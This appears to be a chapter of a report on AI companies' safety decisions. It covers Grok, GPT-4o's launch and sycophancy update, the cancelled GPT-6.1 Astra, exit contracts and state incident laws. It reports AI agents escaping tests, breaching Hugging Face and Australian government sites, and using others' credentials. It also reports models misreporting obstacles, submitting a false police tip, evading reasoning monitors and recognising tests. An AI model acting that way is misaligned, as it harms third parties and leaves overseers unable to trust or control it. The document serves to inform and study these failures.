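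Musk's dislike of safeguards accounts for what the other two explanations do not. It explains both the political posts and the sexual images, which otherwise have little in common, and it is the only one of the three that predicts a company would loosen restrictions that its competitors had kept with little difficulty. The evidence also comes from people with different interests. xAI told Grok in its published instructions to be politically incorrect, Musk laughed at the bikini pictures in public, and the former employees say he equated safety with censorship.

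Kim's lawsuit is the main evidence on the other side, because he says Musk expected proper testing and overruled Ba when Ba tried to avoid it. Mullick (2026), in *Former xAI engineer alleges he was fired after raising Grok safety concerns*, notes that the suit does not mainly blame Musk. This helps Kim's case, since Ba had more reason to silence him if his reports would have angered Musk. Musk may also have wanted tests for biological weapons while objecting to limits on what Grok could say or draw, and Kim attributes the campaign against "woke" answers to Musk.

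The views of xAI's owner best explain what Grok was allowed to do, and the rush to catch up best explains why so few people checked it first. Rivalry alone made Google release a chatbot that its reviewers wanted to hold back, but Google's managers still had to argue with those reviewers. At xAI, the owner disagreed with the purpose of the safeguards. The investors did not stand in his way, and by early 2026 the company had little of a safety team to do so.

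## OpenAI's release decisions: GPT-4o in 2024 and GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026

When OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, it had a safety team and written rules, but it kept to its leaders' chosen launch date even though staff had asked for more time. In September 2026 it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release within weeks, because of its own test results. Sam Altman was chief executive both times, and competition was at least as fierce the second time. Comparing the two decisions is therefore useful for finding out what persuades a company to wait.

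OpenAI set out the rules in its Preparedness Framework, published in draft in December 2023. The framework covered four dangers: cyberattacks, biological and similar weapons, persuasion, and models acting on their own. OpenAI would grade each model low, medium, high or critical on each danger, and promised to release it only if no grade was above medium once safeguards were in place. GPT-4o was the first major model the rules applied to.

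### The launch of GPT-4o

Most of what outsiders know about the GPT-4o launch comes from two press investigations. The Washington Post spoke to three people familiar with the tests and to a representative of OpenAI's preparedness team, and the Sun Journal reprinted its article. *Before Mira Murati's surprise exit from OpenAI* (Kahn, Goldman and Hays, 2024), published in Fortune, draws on interviews with current and former employees. Nearly all the people interviewed asked for anonymity.

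| 2024 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | The preparedness representative tells Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and other leaders that time for testing will be tight |
| A few weeks before launch | The team rehearses the tests, books human evaluators in several cities and warns the advisers who review the results that they will have little time |
| Before testing starts | OpenAI invites staff to a launch party |
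| Early May | The team runs the tests in seven to nine days |
| 13 May | Murati presents GPT-4o in a live webcast |
| 14 May | Google opens its developer conference, and OpenAI announces that its co-founder Ilya Sutskever is leaving |
| 17 May | Jan Leike, who led a safety team with Sutskever, explains on X why he has resigned |
| 8 August | OpenAI publishes GPT-4o's system card |

Kahn and colleagues report that OpenAI knew Google would show new AI features on 14 May and scheduled the GPT-4o launch for the day before to take attention away from them. According to one of their sources, safety staff worked 20-hour days and pleaded with Murati for more time. She had delayed earlier launches when they asked, but this time she said the date could not change. OpenAI denies that account and says only its own safety and readiness processes decide when it releases a model.

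The launch party became the best-known detail because OpenAI sent out the invitations before anyone knew whether GPT-4o was safe. But staff expected the model to pass its safety tests, and companies book parties early. The complaint that OpenAI kept to a shortened timetable despite employees' objections is stronger evidence against the company.

OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. The preparedness representative told the Post that a week had been enough to complete the tests, though the timing was "squeezed", and that the team had said afterwards, "Let's not do it again." But one of Fortune's sources says OpenAI had not entirely finished or verified the testing by the launch. Both accounts could be accurate if the team ran every test but had no time to check all the results.

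The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* notes that OpenAI delayed GPT-4o's new voice feature until the autumn for further safety tests, although many users had expected it immediately.

Leike wrote that at OpenAI "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He did not mention GPT-4o, though people often quote the line as a verdict on it. He said that he had disagreed with the leadership for some time and that his team, which studied how to control future systems far more capable than GPT-4o, had struggled to get computing power. His resignation is good evidence about OpenAI's priorities in 2024 but weak evidence about how well the company tested GPT-4o.

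### Whether the tests could have stopped it

OpenAI's safety team preliminarily found that GPT-4o was safe to launch. The model's system card rated its risk low in three categories and barely medium in persuasion, because its text changed people's opinions more than text by human writers did in three of twelve comparisons.

After the launch, according to Fortune's source, a safety researcher found that GPT-4o might deserve a high grade for persuasion, which would have barred its release under OpenAI's rules. OpenAI replied that the later tests had a methodological flaw, and outsiders can't settle the matter without seeing them. It also pointed out that hundreds of millions of people had used GPT-4o safely. Such use is better evidence against faults that cause visible accidents than against persuasion, because people don't usually report that a chatbot has talked them into a false belief.

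In April, the representative and the company's leaders had agreed that if the tests in the first week of May found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. This was a sensible precaution, since nobody would have to choose between releasing a dangerous model and cancelling the launch. But it could only deal with problems that the team found within that week, and the disputed persuasion result came later.

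### A funding round, and tests that took days

OpenAI released its next major model, o1, on 12 September 2024, while it was trying to raise up to $7 billion from investors. A source told Kahn and colleagues that Altman pushed to release o1 almost as soon as it was trained, largely to show those investors that OpenAI was still ahead. Many teams under Murati thought o1 was not ready, but their superiors overruled them. The group that normally makes models safer and more helpful before release was still working on o1 weeks after the launch. Two members of the board's safety committee, Zico Kolter and Paul Nakasone, defended the launch, saying it had demonstrated rigorous evaluations.

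The account of o1's early release links a funding round to a release date more directly than the Uber, Character.AI or xAI cases do. It also fits the idea that founders feel pressure even when investors don't apply it, because nobody claims that an investor asked for o1. But the account of Altman's motive rests on one anonymous source, and no one has traced any harm to the early release.

In April 2025 the *Financial Times*, citing eight people familiar with the tests, reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside testers only days to examine new models, when it had once allowed months. Some testers had less than a week with o3, o1's successor, whereas one person recalled six months for GPT-4. A GPT-4 tester said that some dangerous abilities were found only two months into the work, which is the best argument against short tests. OpenAI answered that automated testing had made it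 faster and that it struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation saves time when testers know what to look for, but it helps much less in finding abilities that nobody has thought of.

Four days later OpenAI published a new version of the Preparedness Framework. It no longer tracked persuasion, the risk on which GPT-4o had come closest to the limit. It also allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI announced the change and that the change did not meaningfully raise the overall risk. This made the argument that a rival would release anyway part of the company's written safety rules, though only under those conditions.

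### The update that flattered users

OpenAI kept changing GPT-4o after its launch. An update that reached users by 25 April 2025 caused the model to flatter them, agree with their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April and published two explanations over the following days.

During training, a model receives a reward for responses that score well, and it learns to give more of them. OpenAI had added a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them. According to OpenAI, the new reward weakened the main one, which had been keeping flattery in check. OpenAI confirmed that this had made GPT-4o more flattering, but nobody outside Character.AI knows whether training on users' behaviour had the same effect there.

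The update passed OpenAI's automated tests, and users in a small trial liked it, but some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI trusted these results over the testers, and later called this the wrong decision. It had no test for flattery, and the trial could not have revealed the problem because it measured whether users liked the answers, and they liked being flattered.

More time would have helped only if someone had used it to build such a test. OpenAI responded by promising to treat behavioural faults, including deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was a tester's judgement and the trials looked good.

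In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* lists less flattery among the new model's improvements, but some customers preferred GPT-4o's style. So many subscribers protested that the company brought GPT-4o back for paying users within days.

### The Raine family's lawsuit

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT running on GPT-4o. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco that August. They allege that Altman brought GPT-4o's launch forward to beat Google, which led OpenAI to compress months of planned safety testing into one week. They also connect the rush to money, noting that OpenAI's valuation later rose from $86 billion to $300 billion.

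Published accounts of the launch support the claims that testing took a week and that OpenAI wanted to beat Google. They don't support the claim that the testing was meant to take months, since the preparedness representative described a plan that the team could carry out in a week. Connecting the shortened tests to the death is harder. The tests that the Post described looked for catastrophic dangers such as help with biological weapons, and another month of them would have revealed nothing about the risk to a lonely teenager. His parents argue that OpenAI should have tested long conversations about suicide instead of single messages. On the day they sued, OpenAI conceded that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation grows longer. Microsoft had learned much the same about Bing's chatbot in February 2023, fifteen months before GPT-4o came out.

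In October 2025 the parents added a claim that may be stronger because it doesn't depend on guessing what a longer test would have found. They say that OpenAI relaxed the model's instructions about suicide twice before Adam's death, first by telling it not to end such conversations and later by removing the subject from its list of forbidden content. The flattering update is not part of the case because it was released two weeks after he died.

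OpenAI denied responsibility in its November 2025 answer to the lawsuit and blamed misuse of the product. It said that ChatGPT had urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that GPT-4o had gone through mental health testing before its release. The case was then heading for a jury trial, and no court had ruled on whether the hurried launch contributed to his death.

### Why OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra

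By 2026 OpenAI was selling agents, models that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. In July some of its models escaped from a test and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI then delayed its next model, GPT-6 Astra, because of the model's hacking ability, and told the White House in advance, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). For two weeks it also paused one kind of training on models intended for release, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* adds that OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

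OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but The Wall Street Journal first reported on 28 September that the company had abandoned the plan. Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* gives a full account of the Journal's story. The new model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing demanding tasks alone, but it did worse than GPT-6 Astra on alignment tests. It was not always honest about what it had done, and it went ahead with work without asking permission, sometimes trying to use outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

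Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar". According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Jain described a trade-off between staying within the scope of a task and avoiding "laziness", and said the model was less lazy than earlier ones.

Suppose a customer asks an agent to update some records, and the agent's account can't open one of the files. A lazy agent gives up, while a persistent one looks for another way in, which could be somebody else's password. Training that rewards finished work will reward the persistent agent unless it also detects how the agent got in. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that its auditing has caught models doing things like using other people's credentials and inventing replacement records without telling the user.

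OpenAI published no scores with its announcement, so outsiders know that GPT-6.1 Astra got worse but not by how much. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, looked safer than the older GPT-5.6 Sol in one set of tests and less safe in another. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI built an evaluation that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it attacks anything beyond its authorised target. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards it has in public use, and that GPT-6 Astra never did. The UK's AI Security Institute got the opposite ranking from simulated hacking exercises. GPT-6 Astra carried out an unauthorised supply-chain attack (planting malicious code in software that the target relies on) in 29.2% of attempts, against 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*.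 The Institute ran its tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and said that the model may have realised the exercise was a simulation.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with a known tendency to overstep in some conditions, then cancelled its successor 25 days later for overstepping more. Most likely, OpenAI compared the new model with the one already on sale and would not release a less trustworthy one.

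Several news reports confuse the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, which failed its own tests, with a pause in training the week before. On 20 September a research model that was supposed to work offline found a gap in its restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. Monitoring software raised an alarm after 15 minutes, and the training run ended about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models until it had better safeguards. The incident involved a different model from GPT-6.1 Astra, and 24 Chasa's *OpenAI отмени пускането на новия си модел GPT-6.1 Astra* reports OpenAI's statement that the pause did not affect GPT-6.1 Astra.

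### What waiting cost

Nobody has published an estimate of the lost revenue. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, so customers waited only two and a half to seven weeks longer for a new top model than they would have under the October plan. The Associated Press called the decision a delay and the Journal called it a cancellation. Both are partly right, because OpenAI dropped the finished model but said it would build later GPT-6 models on the same base.

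OpenAI did lose ground in the meantime. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook GPT-6 Astra on some coding tests, and that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which launched at a lower price, overtook it on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's overall index. OpenAI was already behind Anthropic with business customers, and Bensinger's *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* (2026) described it as scrambling to win them over. GPT-6.1 Astra might have narrowed the gap, but an unreliable agent could also have driven those customers away.

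Waiting did OpenAI less harm because it still had other models to sell. It had GPT-6 Astra, and at its developer conference on 29 September, the day after the announcement, it released a cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Sol, according to Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex’e Getirdi*. In the earlier example of a start-up with one product, waiting cut the chance of success by a third. A few weeks without one of several models can hardly have cut OpenAI's by much. The decision is evidence that a large company will sometimes wait when waiting does it fairly little harm, which is a much weaker finding than that it would give up a market.

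### What OpenAI released instead

GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62 on Artificial Analysis's index, above Gemini 4 Carbon's 60 and below Fable 5.2's 65. OpenAI also cut the standard price of its input and output by 20%. According to the system card, quoted at length in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra and its cheaper sibling, GPT-6.2 Sol, did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of knowing that it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

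Failing to mention an obstacle, such as a missing file that stopped part of the job, is a form of the first fault for which OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI said that extra instructions in Codex, its coding tool, substantially reduce these omissions. It also said that the new models took fewer improper actions, the second fault, in simulated workplaces. OpenAI may well have been right to release GPT-6.2 Astra, but it has never said how much dishonesty would be too much, so outsiders can't check whether it held both models to the same standard.

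Mowshowitz adds that the scores that stayed level may hide worse behaviour in real use if newer models recognise tests more often. OpenAI has some evidence against the simplest form of this worry. In one of its studies, models that often reasoned about how a test worked respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, and models that scored better in the tests also tended to behave better outside them. This gives some reason to trust comparisons between models, though OpenAI accepts that tests that seemed realistic to one generation can look artificial to the next.

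### What had changed between the two decisions

GPT-4o in 2024 mostly answered questions, whereas GPT-6.1 Astra could act on other people's computers. The two release decisions differed partly because models exceeding their authorisation had become a practical danger, and the evidence is strongest for this cause. OpenAI says it built its test for overstepping in response to the Hugging Face incident. After the incident, Altman also said that the company now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour at every stage of training, according to The Insider's *OpenAI объявила о замедлении разработки ИИ после сбоя в контроле над агентами*. OpenAI has not said that GPT-6.1 Astra failed the overstepping test, but the incident led the company to look for the kind of fault it then found.

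Customers' needs are more weakly linked to OpenAI's release decisions. Jain's statement mentions how the model "communicates back to the user", and a business that gives the AI a day's work needs an accurate report of what it did. In Tsoy's model, competition rewards safety when a fault harms the buyer, as an inaccurate report would. The risks the safety team was testing for in 2024, biological weapons and mass persuasion, mainly threaten people who are not OpenAI's customers. Customers also don't always ask for a safer model, as the protests over GPT-4o's removal showed.

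In May 2025, OpenAI promised to block launches over deception, which closely matches the reason for the cancellation. No one at OpenAI has publicly connected the two. The promise gave safety staff a rule to cite that their predecessors lacked, which may matter as much as any change of heart among the leaders.

There is little evidence beyond the timing that government attention led OpenAI to cancel the release. President Trump was due to meet the heads of AI companies the day after the announcement, and OpenAI had recently written to two Democrats in Congress about ways to shut its models down. No official is known to have asked for the cancellation, and Trump had called fears about AI a "hoax". OpenAI may still have wanted good news that week. ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* recalls that OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in 2019 as too dangerous, and The Decoder thinks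 the attention was useful to the company. If publicity was the motive, OpenAI could become less cautious once press coverage declines.

The lawsuits have no visible connection to the cancellation. The Raine case concerns a teenager's conversations, and no account of the decision gives it as a reason. Rivalry can't explain the change either, because it was strong both times, though it may have become a little easier to resist. Anthropic was also calling for a slowdown, and a company loses less by waiting when its main competitor says it will wait too. OpenAI was preparing a stock market listing, which it has postponed, and this could have given investors a reason to want either a quick launch or no further scandal.

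Keeping a model from the public removes only part of the danger. According to Boston 25 News (2026), citing the Journal, many of the known incidents involved internal OpenAI models that the company never meant to release. ITPro notes that OpenAI did not say whether it would keep testing GPT-6.1 Astra internally. Like OpenBrain in *AI 2027*, it could keep using a model that it withheld from customers. The Hugging Face breach also happened during a test, so no rule about releases would have prevented it.

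## Exit contracts and late incident reports: what companies kept secret

On 17 May 2024, four days after OpenAI launched GPT-4o, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox one reason why OpenAI's former employees so rarely criticised the company. She wrote that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement with a non-disparagement clause, which forbade them to criticise it. The clause had no end date, and people who signed could not say that it existed. When a researcher left without comment, outsiders could not tell whether the researcher had no complaints or had agreed not to voice them.

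### What departing staff stood to lose

OpenAI paid its staff partly in equity in the company, which they earned by staying for a number of years. Departing employees who refused to sign the exit agreement, or who signed and then broke it, risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led *AI 2027*, left in April 2024 without signing. He expected to give up about $1.7 million, which he said was at least 85% of his family's wealth.

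Vox explained the threat in a second article on 22 May, based on company documents it had obtained. The papers that set up OpenAI's holding company let it reduce a former employee's stake to nothing and decide who could take part in the sales where staff turned equity into cash. Being shut out of those sales could hurt nearly as much as losing the stake, because OpenAI's equity does not trade on an exchange and a former employee would have no other way to sell it. Some people had only seven days to decide whether to sign.

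Sam Altman replied on X that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. His signature was on the 2023 documents that gave the company these powers, though a chief executive may sign such papers without studying them. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that his team had noticed the problem about a month earlier, but OpenAI did not fix it until 23 May, after six days of bad publicity. It then wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their equity, and it released them from the clause unless it bound both sides.

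Nobody has shown that the contracts hid a particular danger, but they may have affected what regulators learned. In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that whistleblowers had complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements discouraged staff from approaching federal authorities. That same month Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had contained similar clauses, and said the company would not enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns.

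### The letter asking for a right to warn

On 4 June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six signed anonymously, including four who still worked at OpenAI. The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems and have little obligation to share it, which leaves employees among the few people who can hold the companies to account. Ordinary whistleblower laws gave them little protection, because those laws mainly cover reports of illegal acts and most of what worried the signatories was legal.

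"A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" asked companies for four commitments. A company should not use contracts or equity to stop criticism about risks. It should give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. It should let staff speak publicly as long as they protect trade secrets. The company should also not punish someone who publishes confidential information about a risk after the other routes have failed.

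The last request is the hardest for a company to accept, because somebody has to judge whether the other routes have failed. An employee may be impatient or mistaken, and a company would probably never rule against itself. The signatories partly answered this objection by accepting that people should first use an adequate anonymous process once one existed. This sensibly puts the burden on the company, which can make leaks harder to justify by building a process that works. OpenAI responded that it already had an anonymous hotline and welcomed debate.

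### The agent incidents of 2026

Employees can warn only about what someone at the company has noticed. In 2026, AI agents acted on outsiders' systems during tests and training, and in several cases their developers found out only weeks or months later.

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, announced an intrusion on 16 July. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company had detected the intruder, an autonomous AI agent system, earlier that week. OpenAI confirmed on 21 July that the agents were the ones that had escaped from its test, for which it had switched off the usual safeguards.

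Anthropic then searched its own records and found three cases in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems during a hacking exercise. It described them in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with the firm that ran the exercises.

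The Australian case began when an internal OpenAI model was asked to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria. The model had trouble finding the figure and got into non-public parts of a Medicare statistics site run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the national health insurance scheme. OpenAI has found no sign that the model reached anyone's medical records. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) lists activity on three other agencies' sites, most of it involving public or aggregate data.

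Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) covers milder events. In the best known, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. It submitted a tip claiming to have seen someone who matched the description, although the page described no suspect. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* notes that the instructions prohibited logging in or giving personal information but did not prohibit submitting forms. The police system marked the tip as spam, and no detective saw it.

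| Incident in 2026 | Date of event | Developer found it | Those affected heard | Public heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, three organisations | From April | 24 July | 27 July (two of the three) | 30 July |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | July | July, after warning signs in May | Hugging Face detected it itself | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI |
| OpenAI, Services Australia | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September, from the Australian government |
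| Anthropic, Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | By 9 October, first from the police |

### Why each report came late

Poor monitoring left Anthropic's first three incidents unnoticed for up to three months. Anthropic concedes that checking the internet connections beforehand, or reading the logs more thoroughly, could have prevented the incidents or exposed them sooner. It began its review of 141,006 test runs on 23 July and had identified all three incidents by the next day. Within three days of that, it told the two organisations it could reach, neither of which had noticed anything.

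Anthropic started checking its own tests because OpenAI had disclosed its incident two days earlier. OpenAI's disclosure thus helped expose a fault at Anthropic, a kind of benefit that a company thinking only of its own reputation will tend to ignore. If OpenAI had described its first warning signs when they appeared, Anthropic might have started checking nearly two months sooner.

Those signs appeared in May. *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* (Metz and Stone) reports that by 26 May the models under test had reached the open internet, and that a team inside OpenAI saw it happen. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI nevertheless let the evaluation continue. About seven weeks before the breach, then, someone at OpenAI knew that the barrier had failed, so neither a lack of monitoring nor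 a slow investigation explains the decision. That was a far longer warning than Robbie Miller's email gave Uber's executives before the crash in Tempe. OpenAI now accepts, with hindsight, that some of the early signals could have led it to act sooner.

OpenAI's silence between 16 and 21 July is less troubling. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* reports that OpenAI says its own security team had also spotted the unusual activity. Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks* cites a person familiar with the matter, who said OpenAI had been in touch with the US government since learning of the breach. Five days is a short time to establish what several models had done, but it was long enough for Hugging Face's customers to wonder who had attacked the company when OpenAI could have told them.

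The Australian delay has three parts with different causes. For the first 54 days, OpenAI apparently did not know about the incident because its monitoring had missed it. It found the incident in a review of billions of test and training runs, which it started after the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI says its current systems would have detected the activity and alerted staff.

OpenAI knew about the breach for the next 29 days and did not tell Australia. According to Smalley and Greig (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, OpenAI said it wanted to investigate first and provide a full account. Some of the evidence fits this explanation, since OpenAI did eventually write without being asked and offered to brief the agency and hand over evidence. But the notice was hardly a full account. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare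 breach* (2026), a timeline drawn from documents tabled in the Australian parliament, quotes the email, in which OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, such as passwords. Eighteen days later, OpenAI's public statement listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. OpenAI may have learned more in between, but if it could send an incomplete notice then, it could also have sent one in August.

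OpenAI could also publish quickly. On 26 August, two weeks after it recorded the Medicare incident, it released a long technical report on Hugging Face, and Australia had still heard nothing. It also had commercial reasons to be careful, since it is involved in building a large data centre outside Sydney, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*. None of this proves concealment, and a company that meant to hide the breach would not have reported it at all. The most likely explanation seems to be a slow investigation in which no one was responsible for warning the victim. The effect on Services Australia was much the same as concealment, because the weakness in its site stayed open for at least a month after OpenAI knew about it.

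The Australian government was largely responsible for the last 14 days of the delay. OpenAI had sent its email to an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Staff checked the inbox once a day and saw the email after almost 36 hours. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office heard about it nine days after the email arrived. Information Age reports that government staff worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready. So both sides kept quiet for part of this time, though the government could reasonably say that it was repairing the site.

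In *How we will do better for Australia*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI apologised for both the access and its handling of the matter. Kwon, who had apologised for the exit contracts two years before, apologised again at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. Both times, he was explaining why OpenAI had known about a problem for about a month before telling the people concerned.

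OpenAI did not notify one of the four Australian agencies, the Institute of Health and Welfare, because the activity there "seemed consistent with public access". But the agent had first tried and failed to get past that agency's access controls, so OpenAI's criterion apparently did not require reporting an unsuccessful break-in.

Philadelphia police complained of a "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" the false tip. Anthropic took 72 days to notice the tip and another nine to report it, so poor monitoring caused nearly all of the delay. Claude had sent the tip five days before Anthropic's July review began, but the review covered only hacking tests and missed the tip, which came from an ordinary browsing exercise. According to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, the police then announced the incident themselves, ahead of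 Anthropic's report, in the interests of "full government transparency".

Unlike the Cruise case, in which staff knew about the dragging that same night and left it out of a written report, the agent incidents were mostly failures to look, followed in Australia by a failure to pass on what people had found. These failures are less serious than concealment, but they are probably harder to fix with penalties for lying.

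### The case for keeping secrets

Some secrecy protects the public. The most obvious example is a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer's safeguards. A company cannot undo an accidental release of them. Staff have good reason not to reveal how a company guards its weights, and the right-to-warn letter does not ask them to disclose this.

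Reports of break-ins raise a similar problem. Until a government site is repaired, other intruders can use a detailed account of how an agent entered it. Anthropic withheld the names of most of the organisations in its October report at their request. Security researchers have long handled this problem by telling the owner of a faulty system privately, allowing time for a repair, and then publishing. This practice justifies a delay in telling the public, but not in telling the owner, who is the only one able to make the repair, so it does not support OpenAI's 29 days of silence towards Australia.

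Trade secrets are a weaker but legitimate reason for secrecy. A company that spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a training method may keep rivals from copying it, and under some assumptions secrecy about progress also slows a race. Since 2016, however, a US federal statute has let people disclose trade secrets in confidence to officials or a lawyer to report a suspected crime or other violation of law. The statute does not cover dangers that break no law, the gap the letter's signatories had pointed out.

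None of these reasons supports a non-disparagement clause. OpenAI's confidentiality agreements already covered its weights, methods and plans, so the clause added only a ban on criticism. An opinion such as "the company tests its models too quickly" doesn't reveal anything a competitor could copy.

Companies can also share secrets with an outsider who promises to keep them. After its July incidents, Anthropic invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to investigate. Anthropic says that METR may see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and that employees may share confidential information with it. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, but Anthropic intends to give METR as long as it needs. This is close to the independent body that the letter requested, except that Anthropic chose the investigator and didn't have to invite one. Lawrence Chan, a former METR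 researcher, told Axios that testers rely on companies' voluntary access and so "have to stay on their good side" (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*).

### What California, New York and Illinois require

Three American states have passed laws that make some of these voluntary practices mandatory. The laws are aimed mainly at "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and all three require them to publish a safety framework like OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

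California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority. The law defines four kinds of incident:

1. someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, and death or injury results;
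2. a catastrophic risk comes about and does harm;
3. the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
4. a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to bring out such behaviour.

"Catastrophic" here means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. The state keeps the reports confidential and will publish an anonymized summary each year, starting in 2027. Large developers must also regularly send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of models. This is one of the few rules that apply to models nobody intends to release.

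SB 53 also forbids contracts and retaliation that stop safety staff from reporting a serious danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or managers who can act on it. Large developers must run an internal channel for anonymous reports and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. The law does not require an independent audit.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It shortens the incident-reporting deadline to 72 hours and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to receive the reports. According to the governor, the 72 hours start when a company determines that an incident has occurred. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation. New York relies on its general labour law to protect whistleblowers, which covers employees who disclose a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

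Illinois's SB 315, which Governor J. B. Pritzker signed in July 2026, follows the same general model and takes effect on the same date. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. Illinois's general whistleblower law, like New York's, covers reports of substantial dangers as well as illegal acts.

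### Which incidents would have counted

Only SB 53 was in force in the summer of 2026, and it probably covered at most one of the incidents. Nobody was killed or injured, and no one has estimated the damage at anywhere near $1 billion. That rules out the first three of the four kinds of incident the law covers, leaving only a model deceiving its developer.

The Hugging Face breach comes closest. Metz and Stone report that the models got around OpenAI's restrictions on internet access and messaging other agents. The exemption for tests might not apply, because OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking ability rather than deception. OpenAI could argue that exploiting a software flaw is not deceiving anyone, and that the episode did not show a materially higher risk of a catastrophe. If the law did apply and the 15 days started on 26 May, when staff saw the models reach the internet, OpenAI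 had to report by 10 June, a month before the breach. If they started in mid-July, its contacts with the authorities may have been enough.

Even a report on 10 June would have gone confidentially to California's emergency office. SB 53 would not have required OpenAI to warn Hugging Face, and the office might well not have known how to respond in time.

The Australian case does not fit the fourth kind, because the model got round Services Australia's controls, not OpenAI's. Anthropic's three incidents do not fit either, since the models were using a connection that people had left open by mistake. The false tip falls far below the threshold. The New York act would probably lead to the same result in each case, because amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul brought its text close to California's. The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was broader. It covered a model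 acting on its own in a way that nobody had requested, if this showed an increased risk of critical harm, so the Hugging Face breach would have been much more likely to qualify.

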